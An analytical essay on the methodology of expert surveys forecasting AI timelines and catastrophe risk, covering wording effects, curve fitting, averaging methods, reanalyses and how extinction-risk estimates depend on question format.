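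But respondents also gave later dates for single occupations than for HLMI. In 2016 they put HLMI 45 years away. They put the automation of AI researchers' work 80 years away if their first degrees were from Europe, 109 if from Asia and 124 if from North America. In 2023 surgeons and AI researchers still came after HLMI, as did one narrow task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. These answers are inconsistent if HLMI means that machines can do every task better than people, since those tasks include a surgeon's. The inconsistency therefore appears even when respondents consider only one occupation.

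Respondents probably read HLMI as a general level of ability, roughly "AI as clever as we are", and don't check it against every kind of work. If so, HLMI means something different to them than FAOL does, though the definitions don't contain this difference. People may also be more likely to think of physical work when they read "occupation" than when they read "task", or may assume that automating an occupation means employers replacing the workers. The RAND review made a similar assumption about FAOL. Connacher Murphy, who works on another expert survey, told Bouchard (2025), in a discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent.

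ESPAI also contains a cruder, indirect estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is a much smaller achievement than doing every task.

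The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their wording, the proviso and the questions that precede them, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. To find the cause, AI Impacts could add the proviso to the FAOL question for some respondents, and ask others about HLMI only after they have thought about surgeons and truck drivers. Until then, it is misleading to cite 2047 as the date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do all human jobs, because they said 2116 when asked about jobs.

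### A share of votes reported as a probability

ESPAI's respondents gave different answers to questions that its designers thought nearly equivalent. In a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the designers themselves confused two different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since 2025, repeatedly questioning experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

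One early question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for what had happened by then. In a post announcing the results, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so a person who puts the chance of an eruption at 49% should answer near 0%, and a person who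 puts it at 51% should answer near 100%.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that an expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 15% will choose it anyway if progress is slower. If this expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, the expected share of votes is:

> (0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.15) = 0.32

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the expert does best by stating the expected share, which is 32%. An expert who has the same view of the panel but answers 23% therefore puts the chance of rapid progress at only about 11%.

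Bouchard also criticised the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The question offered nothing slower, which may have led respondents to treat this much progress as the minimum. Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the logical objection, but respondents who understand the instruction can still be influenced by the examples. According to Murphy, LEAP includes tests of such effects, and their results would be better evidence than either side's intuitions.

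The institute quickly accepted that it should have included the words "best matching" when reporting the results. By 2 December 2025 it had also corrected the larger error. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy defended the unusual form of the question because accurate predictions of the panel's later vote can be rewarded even if nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true.

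The correction fixes the description of the answers, but it can't show which question respondents thought they were answering. At least one panellist, an experienced forecaster, has said he misread the question. It ran to several pages because it included all three scenarios. If the institute's own staff mixed up votes and probabilities, some respondents surely did too. The error affected one question out of 18 and does not discredit LEAP's other results, but the 23% is probably a mixture of answers to two questions.

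### The same people three years later

Finding out whether experts have changed their minds requires surveying the same people again, so in 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match with their earlier ones. These 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same form of the question as in 2016.

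Over three years, the respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant and suggested that the sample was too small to detect a change.

The results look odder when separated by question form.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied years (27 people)** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
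| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Supplied probabilities (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The people who gave years barely changed their answers overall (p = 0.86), and their date for a 50% chance came a little closer. The people who gave probabilities cut them by half or more (p = 0.03). If their views had stayed the same, their probabilities should have risen slightly, because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in 2016 and by 2059 in 2019. The apparent delay to 2076 therefore comes mainly from 22 people who answered one form of the question. It is weak evidence that AI researchers became more pessimistic about progress between 2016 and 2019.

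The lack of a significant shift also doesn't show that individuals gave stable answers. If half the group had moved their dates 20 years earlier and the other half 20 years later, the average would have stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues tested for a common movement in one direction. Reliability in the narrow sense depends on how closely each person's second answer matches the first, which group averages can't show.

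The new sample in 2019 gave a date of 2060. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 2058 for the 2016 respondents, whose answers they recombined by their own method, and conclude that expert opinion was stable. But the new sample was given an easier definition, under which machines need only do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, so expert opinion may have shifted towards later dates, with the change of definition cancelling out the shift.

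### From one round to the next

ESPAI used the same definitions in each round, but its forecasts did not all move in the same direction between 2016 and 2022. The date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060, while the date for FAOL moved later by 26 years. Of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three, even though AI could arguably already do some of them. Among the four occupations, the date moved later for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and earlier for AI researchers.

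Some movement towards later dates is reasonable. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it had not arrived by 2022. A consistent forecaster would then move their dates back a little. This could explain why the date for a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2029, but not why the HLMI and FAOL dates moved in opposite directions.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey for 13 of 18 milestones. The date for a bestselling novel written by AI, for example, moved almost 25 years earlier. The team had made the milestones harder by asking when someone would achieve them publicly, not just when they would become feasible, so it took the earlier dates as a sign of real optimism. But it had also changed the set years from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. Given the HLMI results, this change is too important to ignore, because respondents who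 see short horizons may infer that the event is close.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is much more convincing. In about fourteen months, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The dates for all four occupations also moved earlier, as did those for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks, though the average change for the tasks was only one year. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who supplied years, using a method that sets aside the most extreme answers, and found that the time remaining until a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). About one year of that is the time between the surveys. The rest is too large to attribute to chance differences in who answered.

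A change in the surveyed population is also an unlikely cause. Authors from the four venues added in 2023 differed from NeurIPS and ICML authors by only about three months on the HLMI date and about six years on the FAOL date, which is small compared with the 48-year shift in FAOL. A change in the regional mix would not be enough either. Respondents with first degrees from Asia differed from the rest by 11 years, so a rise of ten percentage points in their share would have moved the overall date by only about one year.

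Other differences between the rounds are harder to rule out. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and those who finish may differ from those who don't. The field's membership also changes over longer periods. The 2023 respondents had a median of five years in their area, so many of them could not have answered in 2016. Differences between those two rounds therefore partly reflect who has joined the field since.

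The best explanation for the 2023 shift is that respondents learned from new evidence. They had all seen ChatGPT, and answers to many different questions moved in the same direction soon after its release. Respondents may still have overreacted, or may have been catching up with progress they should have foreseen in 2022. The survey can show that researchers changed their minds, but not that the new date is more accurate than the old one. The band of uncertainty around the 2023 curve is narrower because more people answered. Individual forecasts were as scattered as before, so the narrower band is not evidence that the new date is more accurate.

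### Whether there is a belief to measure

A sceptic could go further and argue that respondents form their opinions about HLMI only when asked. If they already had a date in mind, changing the form of the question would not double the predicted time until HLMI. On this view, the average of 1,700 such opinions is no better than a single one.

Some findings support scepticism about these surveys. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so most of the others probably worked out an answer on the spot. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early researchers expect near-term milestones and how early they expect human-level AI. One would expect a person with a settled picture of how AI will develop to connect the two.

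Still, an unstable number can come from a real but vague belief. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is unlikely within five years and likely within a hundred. That belief is compatible with both 17 years and 34, so the form of the question can affect which one the researcher gives. Some patterns also recur across rounds, which would be hard to explain if respondents had no beliefs at all. In both 2016 and 2023, respondents expected machines to replace truck drivers well before surgeons, and surgeons before AI researchers. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI earlier than those with first degrees from North America in every published round and in the 2019 survey.

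Murphy made a related point in the discussion under the post by Bouchard, where he warned another commenter against the view that "the existence of noise implies the nonexistence of signal". This is right, but the defence works better for some kinds of error than for others. One can think of each answer as a sum:

> answer = belief + effect of the wording + individual noise

Averaging over many people removes most of the individual noise, because some people guess too early and others too late. But a question's wording pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove that effect. The size of ESPAI therefore does little to support 2047 as a date. Wording matters at least as much for estimates of human extinction, where it can change the answers by far larger factors.

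The effect of wording cancels out when one compares two rounds that used the same question, provided that the effect has stayed the same. The 2023 results fit this idea well. HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and FAOL from 142 to 93. The answers to the two questions differ by decades, yet both distances shrank by about 35%. Grace and colleagues also note that even the 34 years from the fixed-years form in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both forms together in 2022.

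From 2016 to 2022, the forecasts moved in opposite directions, with the expected time until HLMI shrinking by 18% and the expected time until FAOL growing by 16%. Anyone who uses the surveys to follow expert opinion should trust a change only when the answers to differently worded questions both show it. From 2022 to 2023, both forecasts moved sharply earlier, and this shift is better supported than any of the dates themselves.

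## How many answers are combined into one date

The 2047 date for HLMI combines the answers of 1,714 people, each of whom matched three years with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues clean the data, fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%. They have used essentially this method since 2016.

### From three points to a curve

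Respondents in 2023 gave 17,793 answers to timing questions, and the team discarded roughly one in thirteen. Most of the discarded answers were incomplete or gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The team read an entry such as "2033" as ten years and replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

Each remaining answer gives three points on a curve showing how likely the person thinks it is that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. To fill in the rest of the curve, the team assumes that it belongs to the gamma family, which statisticians often use for waiting times:

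> F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here *t* is the number of years from the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. If a person's answers are the dates t₁, t₂ and t₃ with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the computer looks for the *k* and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

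> (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The sum is rarely zero, because two points determine the curve. The ratio between their dates fixes *k*, and the dates themselves then fix θ, which leaves nothing to adjust for the third point. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. The only gamma curve through those two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, which is close to the median third answer of 50 years in 2023. If the person's third answer is 100 years, the curve gives 99% at that date instead of 90%, and moving it closer to that answer moves it away from the other two points.

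Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, found the typical fit acceptable but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error treats this as a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than 60% in place of 50%. Yet it turns a person with real doubts into one with almost none. Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss, which adds up the following quantity over the three points, where *p* is the person's probability and *q* is the curve's:

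> −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

By this measure, moving from 90% to 99.98% is more than 25 times as bad as moving from 50% to 60%. But switching to log loss barely changes the combined curve. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the poor fits matter so little. Part of the reason may be that the 50% point matters most for the headline date, and in the poor fits he examined, the worst error was always at the 10% or 90% point.

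### An example with three respondents

Once every person has a curve, the team averages the probabilities for each year:

> average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Suppose, for example, that Ana, Ben and Carl put the 50% date for some event 10, 20 and 200 years away. The simplest gamma curve for each person is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the number of years until that person's 50% date. Under this curve, the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every *m* years.

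| Years from now | Ana (m = 10) | Ben (m = 20) | Carl (m = 200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 25.5 | 83% | 59% | 8% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 16% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 29% | 75% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The median respondent, Ben, says 20 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25.5 years, and the mean of the three answers is 77 years. A newspaper could report any of these as the date the group expects.

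The differences grow if Carl answers "never". The median is still 20 years, but the averaged curve now reaches 50% after 29 years. If the analyst enters "never" as 100 million years, the mean of the dates is 33 million years. Dropping his answer instead brings the averaged curve to 50% after 14 years. Leaving out people who answer "never" therefore makes the group look more confident that the event is near.

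Real surveys show the same pattern. In the 2023 ESPAI, people asked when FAOL would become 50% likely gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of 784,000 years. About three answers of "never" among the roughly 390 people who saw this form of the question would be enough to produce that mean. A milder version of the same problem explains the 41-year gap between the median and mean dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 would move the mean by about 18 years.

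Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarized their 2018 survey answers in three ways. For a single system able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, the 50% date was 50 years away by the median answer, 106 by the mean and 56 by the median of the fitted curves. They had discarded answers above 5,000 years as meaning "never", so even the mean excludes the most skeptical answers.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

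Statisticians call ESPAI's method vertical averaging, because it averages the heights of the curves on a graph with years along the bottom. Horizontal averaging takes a probability, such as 50%, and averages the dates at which the curves reach it. In the example, this gives 77 years.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate the difference with two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart. With dates, one expert might expect an event around 2035 and another around 2065, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Vertical averaging produces two humps, with 2050 in the dip between them and a standard deviation of 18 years. Horizontal averaging produces one hump centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. It therefore makes 2050 the most likely date, although both experts thought it unlikely, and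 hides their disagreement.

Vertical averaging has the opposite weakness, since the averaged curve is too wide if each expert is well calibrated. The evidence Taylor and Meng review does not settle which method is more accurate. Horizontal averaging did better in surveys of professional economic forecasters, and the results for electricity prices were mixed. Vertical averaging was noticeably more accurate in collections of expert judgements from many fields, which are the closest match to ESPAI. Taylor and Meng suggest averaging along a slanted line between the two extremes and choosing the angle from past results, but ESPAI has no past results for HLMI. Even the curators of a hub for weekly forecasts of US Covid deaths, who could check their forecasts within weeks, changed methods twice, from the horizontal average to the median and then to a weighted horizontal average.

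The median gives the same answer whether it combines the curves vertically or horizontally. If at least half of the curves have reached 50% by 2050, then at least half of the 50% dates are no later than 2050. Adamczewski wrote that this equivalence was probably a theorem but that he had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* had shown in 2013 that it holds under certain conditions. The same paper found the median better calibrated than the averaged curve when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI researchers, who read the same papers and have little practice at forecasting.

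Doubters also affect the mean and the median differently. In the example, the median curve is Ben's, which reaches 90% after 66 years. The averaged curve takes 347 years because its last stretch depends entirely on Carl's curve. The median is useful for describing a typical respondent, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme views more influence. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while this method gives 1%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it directly to ESPAI, because anyone who is certain has odds of zero or infinity and so determines the group's answer alone. He therefore capped extreme forecasts. The result roughly matched the ordinary average when he raised forecasts below about 10% and lowered those above about 90% to those limits. In effect, a forecast of 0.1% changes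 the published curve in almost the same way as a forecast of 10%. He considers this a severe loss of information, since half of the respondents were explicitly asked about 10% and 90%.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In his 2024 report, Adamczewski changed four things about how AI Impacts had analysed and presented the 2023 answers. He rated his confidence that each change was an improvement.

| Original analysis | Adamczewski's version | Effect | His confidence |
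|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma curve for each person | Flexible curve through all three points | Minimal | High |
| Mean of the curves | Median of the curves | High | Very low |
| Separate results for HLMI and FAOL | One combined result | High | Moderate |
| A random selection of individual curves | Shaded area for the middle half of the curves | High | Very high |

The first two changes affect the calculation, while the other two mainly affect what readers take from it. He is very unsure about the median, which makes a large difference. He is confident about the flexible curves, but they hardly matter. The curves are his own proprietary method, so he had some reason to find that they made a difference, and it counts in his favour that he reports they don't.

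| Calculation | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(He gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

The combined result in the last column reaches 80% seven years before HLMI does alone, even though it includes the much more sceptical FAOL answers, because it uses the median. A substantial minority thinks FAOL is very unlikely for centuries. Their answers delay the averaged FAOL curve's 80% point until 2843, but the median takes no account of how late their dates are. It therefore makes the profession look more certain. Only 55 years separate the combined result's 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL under the original method.

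The reanalysis used the same expert answers as the original analysis, although a forum post that quoted it was titled *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. According to Adamczewski, the original method and his own give very similar 50% dates for HLMI and for FAOL when each is analysed separately. The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from giving the FAOL answers equal weight in the headline date.

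He argues for combining the two partly because their definitions describe nearly the same event, despite the differences in the questions around them, and partly because people who quote a date usually quote only the earlier one, for HLMI. He looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

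The combined date depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting every answer equally would give an earlier date. Combining the answers also cancels the effects of their wording only if one question makes people answer too early and the other makes them answer too late by a similar amount, and nobody knows whether this is true. Adamczewski replies that ESPAI already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, so anyone who objects to combining should publish those separately too. Publishing them separately would be sensible for researchers, but a short news report has no room for four dates. For news reports, he recommends giving a range (a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103) instead of a single year.

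AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds. Anyone comparing a later date with 2047 needs to check that both used the same method, because a switch from mean to median, or from HLMI to the combined event, could look like a change of opinion.

### A narrow band and a wide range of answers

ESPAI's graphs have a shaded 95% confidence band around the averaged curve. The band shows roughly how much the average might have differed if chance had selected other people from the same population, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Grace and colleagues produced it in 2017 by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of respondents from the existing ones, allowing the same person to appear more than once, recalculated the average, and repeated this 10,000 times. The band covers the middle 95% of those averages for each year.

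The answers from 2023 show how different this is from agreement. Of the 837 people who gave probabilities for set years, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within 20 years anywhere from 4% to 75%, and the mean was about 35%. If the standard deviation of the answers is about 30 percentage points, then:

> standard error of the average = 30 / √837 ≈ 1 point

The 95% band would then extend only about two percentage points either side of the average, from 33% to 37%, although most respondents gave answers outside it. Quadrupling the sample would halve the width of the band, but the researchers would disagree as much as before. Adamczewski found that an area containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, so his own graph shows only the middle half. For HLMI and FAOL combined, that half ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

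Part of this range comes from differences between the questions, but people who saw the same question also disagreed widely. When asked for the year in which HLMI would become 50% likely, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was similarly divided in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of its experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

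An average can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from individuals' curves, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The averaged curve reaches 50% soon after 2100, although many researchers are almost sure that machines will be able to do every job by then and many others are almost sure that they won't.

### When averaging removes mistakes

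An average can still be useful when experts disagree, because unrelated mistakes largely cancel out. Taylor and Meng prove that the averaged forecast does at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, as measured by a standard score that extends the Brier score to whole probability curves.

The guarantee is modest. Suppose three experts give an event a 10%, 40% and 70% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. The averaged forecast of 40% scores 0.36, an improvement of 0.06. If they had said 10%, 20% and 30%, their scores would have averaged 0.647, and the averaged forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64. The gain is much smaller in the second case because all three experts made similar errors.

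A standard formula shows how much shared mistakes limit a large survey. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, *n* the number of people, and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors:

> variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If respondents' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero, and averaging 1,714 answers reduces the typical error to about one forty-first of an individual's. If ρ is 0.1, the typical error falls only to about a third of an individual's, the same as averaging ten independent answers. Inviting another 20,000 researchers would make almost no difference. Nobody knows the value of ρ for HLMI, but several findings suggest that it is well above zero.

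In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, and those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Independent mistakes would have mostly cancelled out within each group, leaving the two averages close together. The members of at least one group must therefore have shared a large error, and the published figure of 45 years lies between two averages that may both be wrong.

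The thirteen-year shift after ChatGPT also suggests that researchers share errors. If 2047 is a better estimate than the 2060 given in 2022, researchers in 2022 all lacked the same information, and surveying ten times as many of them would not have supplied it. Researchers also learn about progress from the same papers, benchmark results and news stories, so an exaggerated or overlooked result can mislead thousands of them at once.

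Earlier surveys are part of this common reading. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the 2023 invitations linked to previous rounds. A respondent with no firm view could have started from the published date and adjusted it slightly, which would carry any error in that date into the new average.

Shared incentives may also push answers in one direction, though it's hard to say which. Researchers benefit when funders expect rapid progress, but may also fear looking foolish if they predict too much. Anonymity should weaken both motives without removing the habits of thought they encourage. Taking the median doesn't correct a shared error, because if everyone's date is ten years too late, so is the median. Weighting people by their past accuracy could help if some of them avoid the common mistake, but ESPAI's respondents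 have no long record of scored forecasts. A survey can reduce ρ by including people with different training and sources of information, which may improve the average more than adding thousands of authors from the same conferences.

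## Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

ESPAI's second most quoted result, after the 2047 date, is a median estimate of a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. Each respondent gives a single probability, so calculating the median requires no fitted curves. But estimates of catastrophe can depend far more on wording than the dates do, and later events are unlikely to show which wording gave the better answer.

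### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered two questions about the chance of catastrophe. For the long-run question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each person also received one of three shorter questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the any-cause version, future AI advances cause this outcome. In the loss-of-control version, the cause is people's inability to control advanced AI. The hundred-year version adds that time limit to the any-cause question.

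| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run: "extremely bad" impact, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Any cause: extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control: the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year: the same outcome, any cause | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one place and "at least 10%" in others. Only "at least" fits the loss-of-control question, because if 51% had given more than 10%, the median would be higher than 10%.)

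The any-cause question should get the highest answers of the three, because it covers all disasters caused by AI advances, including those caused by loss of control and those within a hundred years. Its answers are higher than those to the hundred-year question but lower than those to the loss-of-control question. The shares differ by only four percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size. But the medians were in the same order in 2022, so the effect may be real. A named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

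The medians of 5% and 10% also make the answers look further apart than they were. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives 10% or more. Here the median doubled when the share of respondents giving 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%.

AI Impacts argues that the median estimate of the risk over all time must be at least 5%, because the median for the next hundred years alone was 5%. The argument works if respondents noticed the time limit. A smaller share of respondents gave at least 10% when the question included the limit, which suggests that some did notice it.

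### What disempowerment adds

AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover scenarios that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. Respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as "severe" disempowerment. One might include a world in which people live comfortably but machines permanently hold all the power, while another might count only outcomes much closer to extinction.

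The survey's organisers list asking about extinction and disempowerment together among its significant limitations. They see some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability, since several respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. A headline that reports a 5% chance of *extinction* therefore overstates what respondents said, by an amount nobody has measured. Respondents may also think of different causes for the two outcomes, such as an engineered virus for extinction, and governments and companies gradually handing over their decisions to machines for disempowerment. Asking some respondents about extinction alone would show how much including disempowerment changes the estimates.

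### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Grace and colleagues report a mean of 9% for the long-run question, nearly twice the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports a mean of 16.2% for the any-cause question, more than three times the median.

A few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. If ten people answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers account for about three-quarters of that mean. If they were 20% and 30% instead, the mean would fall to 9.3% and the median would still be 5%.

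The real answers must be similarly lopsided. At least half of the any-cause respondents gave 5% or less, and 47% gave 10% or more. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the second group's answers must have averaged at least 28%.

ESPAI's dates come from the mean of respondents' probabilities, whereas its 5% risk estimate is a median. If the team had treated risk as it treated timelines, its headline figure would have been 9% or 16%. The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean also reflects how worried the minority is, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on precautions, but it is easier to distort. Among 1,321 people, every 26 careless answers of 50% add about a percentage point.

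Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the long-run question stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents did not become more pessimistic about the effects of advanced AI over this period, even though they came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner.

The difference between the two means in 2023 is odd, because they come from the same population. An "extremely bad" outcome includes extinction and, for most readers, permanent disempowerment. The long-run question also assumes HLMI will exist, so its answers should, if anything, be higher. The layout of the questions is a likely explanation. Someone can write 50% in a single box without thinking about what else might happen, but dividing 100% among five outcomes means taking those 50 points from the other four.

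### One in 20 or one in 15 million

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a far larger effect. The paper covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated the same questions in 2022. It also describes an experiment with college graduates rather than experts, which produced this effect. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In the other version of the question, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

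With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-15-million chance amounts to about 530. A government might reorganise its priorities to address the first risk and ignore the second.

The two versions differed in both the examples and the answer format, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, though either could have a large effect. The lightning figure may prompt people to compare extinction with freak accidents, and the median answer made extinction fifty times less likely than the lightning accident. The percentage format makes tiny numbers awkward, since 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would think of writing.

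AI Impacts doubts that the answer format is a big problem for ESPAI. Its FAQ argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The college graduates are a counterexample, since their median was 5% in one format and tiny in the other. A better argument is that many ESPAI respondents gave 10%, 50% or more. Even if people who write 5% mean "almost nothing", that would not explain the higher answers.

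The FAQ also calls the effect extreme and says its author knows of only one observation of it. Even if the effect is real, the low numbers are not necessarily better, because people who have just read about lightning may be copying the scale of the examples rather than working out what they believe.

The last argument is that people who have thought about the subject before have probably met other examples of rare events, so if such examples reveal a much lower belief, they should give much lower answers. In ESPAI, their answers were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. But people who already think the risk is high have more reason to keep thinking about it, so the comparison doesn't show how reflection changes an estimate. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training may make researchers less susceptible than the public. They could test this by giving a random tenth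 of their respondents the "1 in X" version.

### Whether 5% means "small, but I don't know"

Respondents may write 5% when they think something is unlikely but have no idea how unlikely. The median was stable from 2016 to 2023, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which supports this explanation. But when Zhang and colleagues asked a different sample the long-run question in 2019, the median was 2%, so the wording does not automatically produce an answer of 5%.

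Some respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% may have meant practically zero, but this could affect at most about a fifth of the answers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so only about 20% gave an answer from 5% up to just under 10%. If all of them wrote 5% and meant practically zero, the median would drop below 5%, but the mean would fall only from 9% to 8%. The claim that *most* researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster therefore depends on taking these answers literally, while the claim that more than a third see at least a 10% chance does not.

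Large round numbers can be as vague as 5%. Some respondents may write 50% because they have no idea, and these answers inflate the mean just as vague answers of 5% inflate the median.

Questions that don't ask for a probability are another way to check whether the concern is real. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI system may follow people's instructions literally without doing what they intended. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. That year, 70% of those asked wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, up from 49% in 2016. These answers suggest that many respondents don't consider the danger negligible, although such research also covers risks much less severe than extinction.

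Yet 55% also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with a 5% estimate, because a researcher can think the public worries about the wrong things and still see some chance of disaster. But it suggests that many of these researchers would not think a headline about experts who fear extinction described them.

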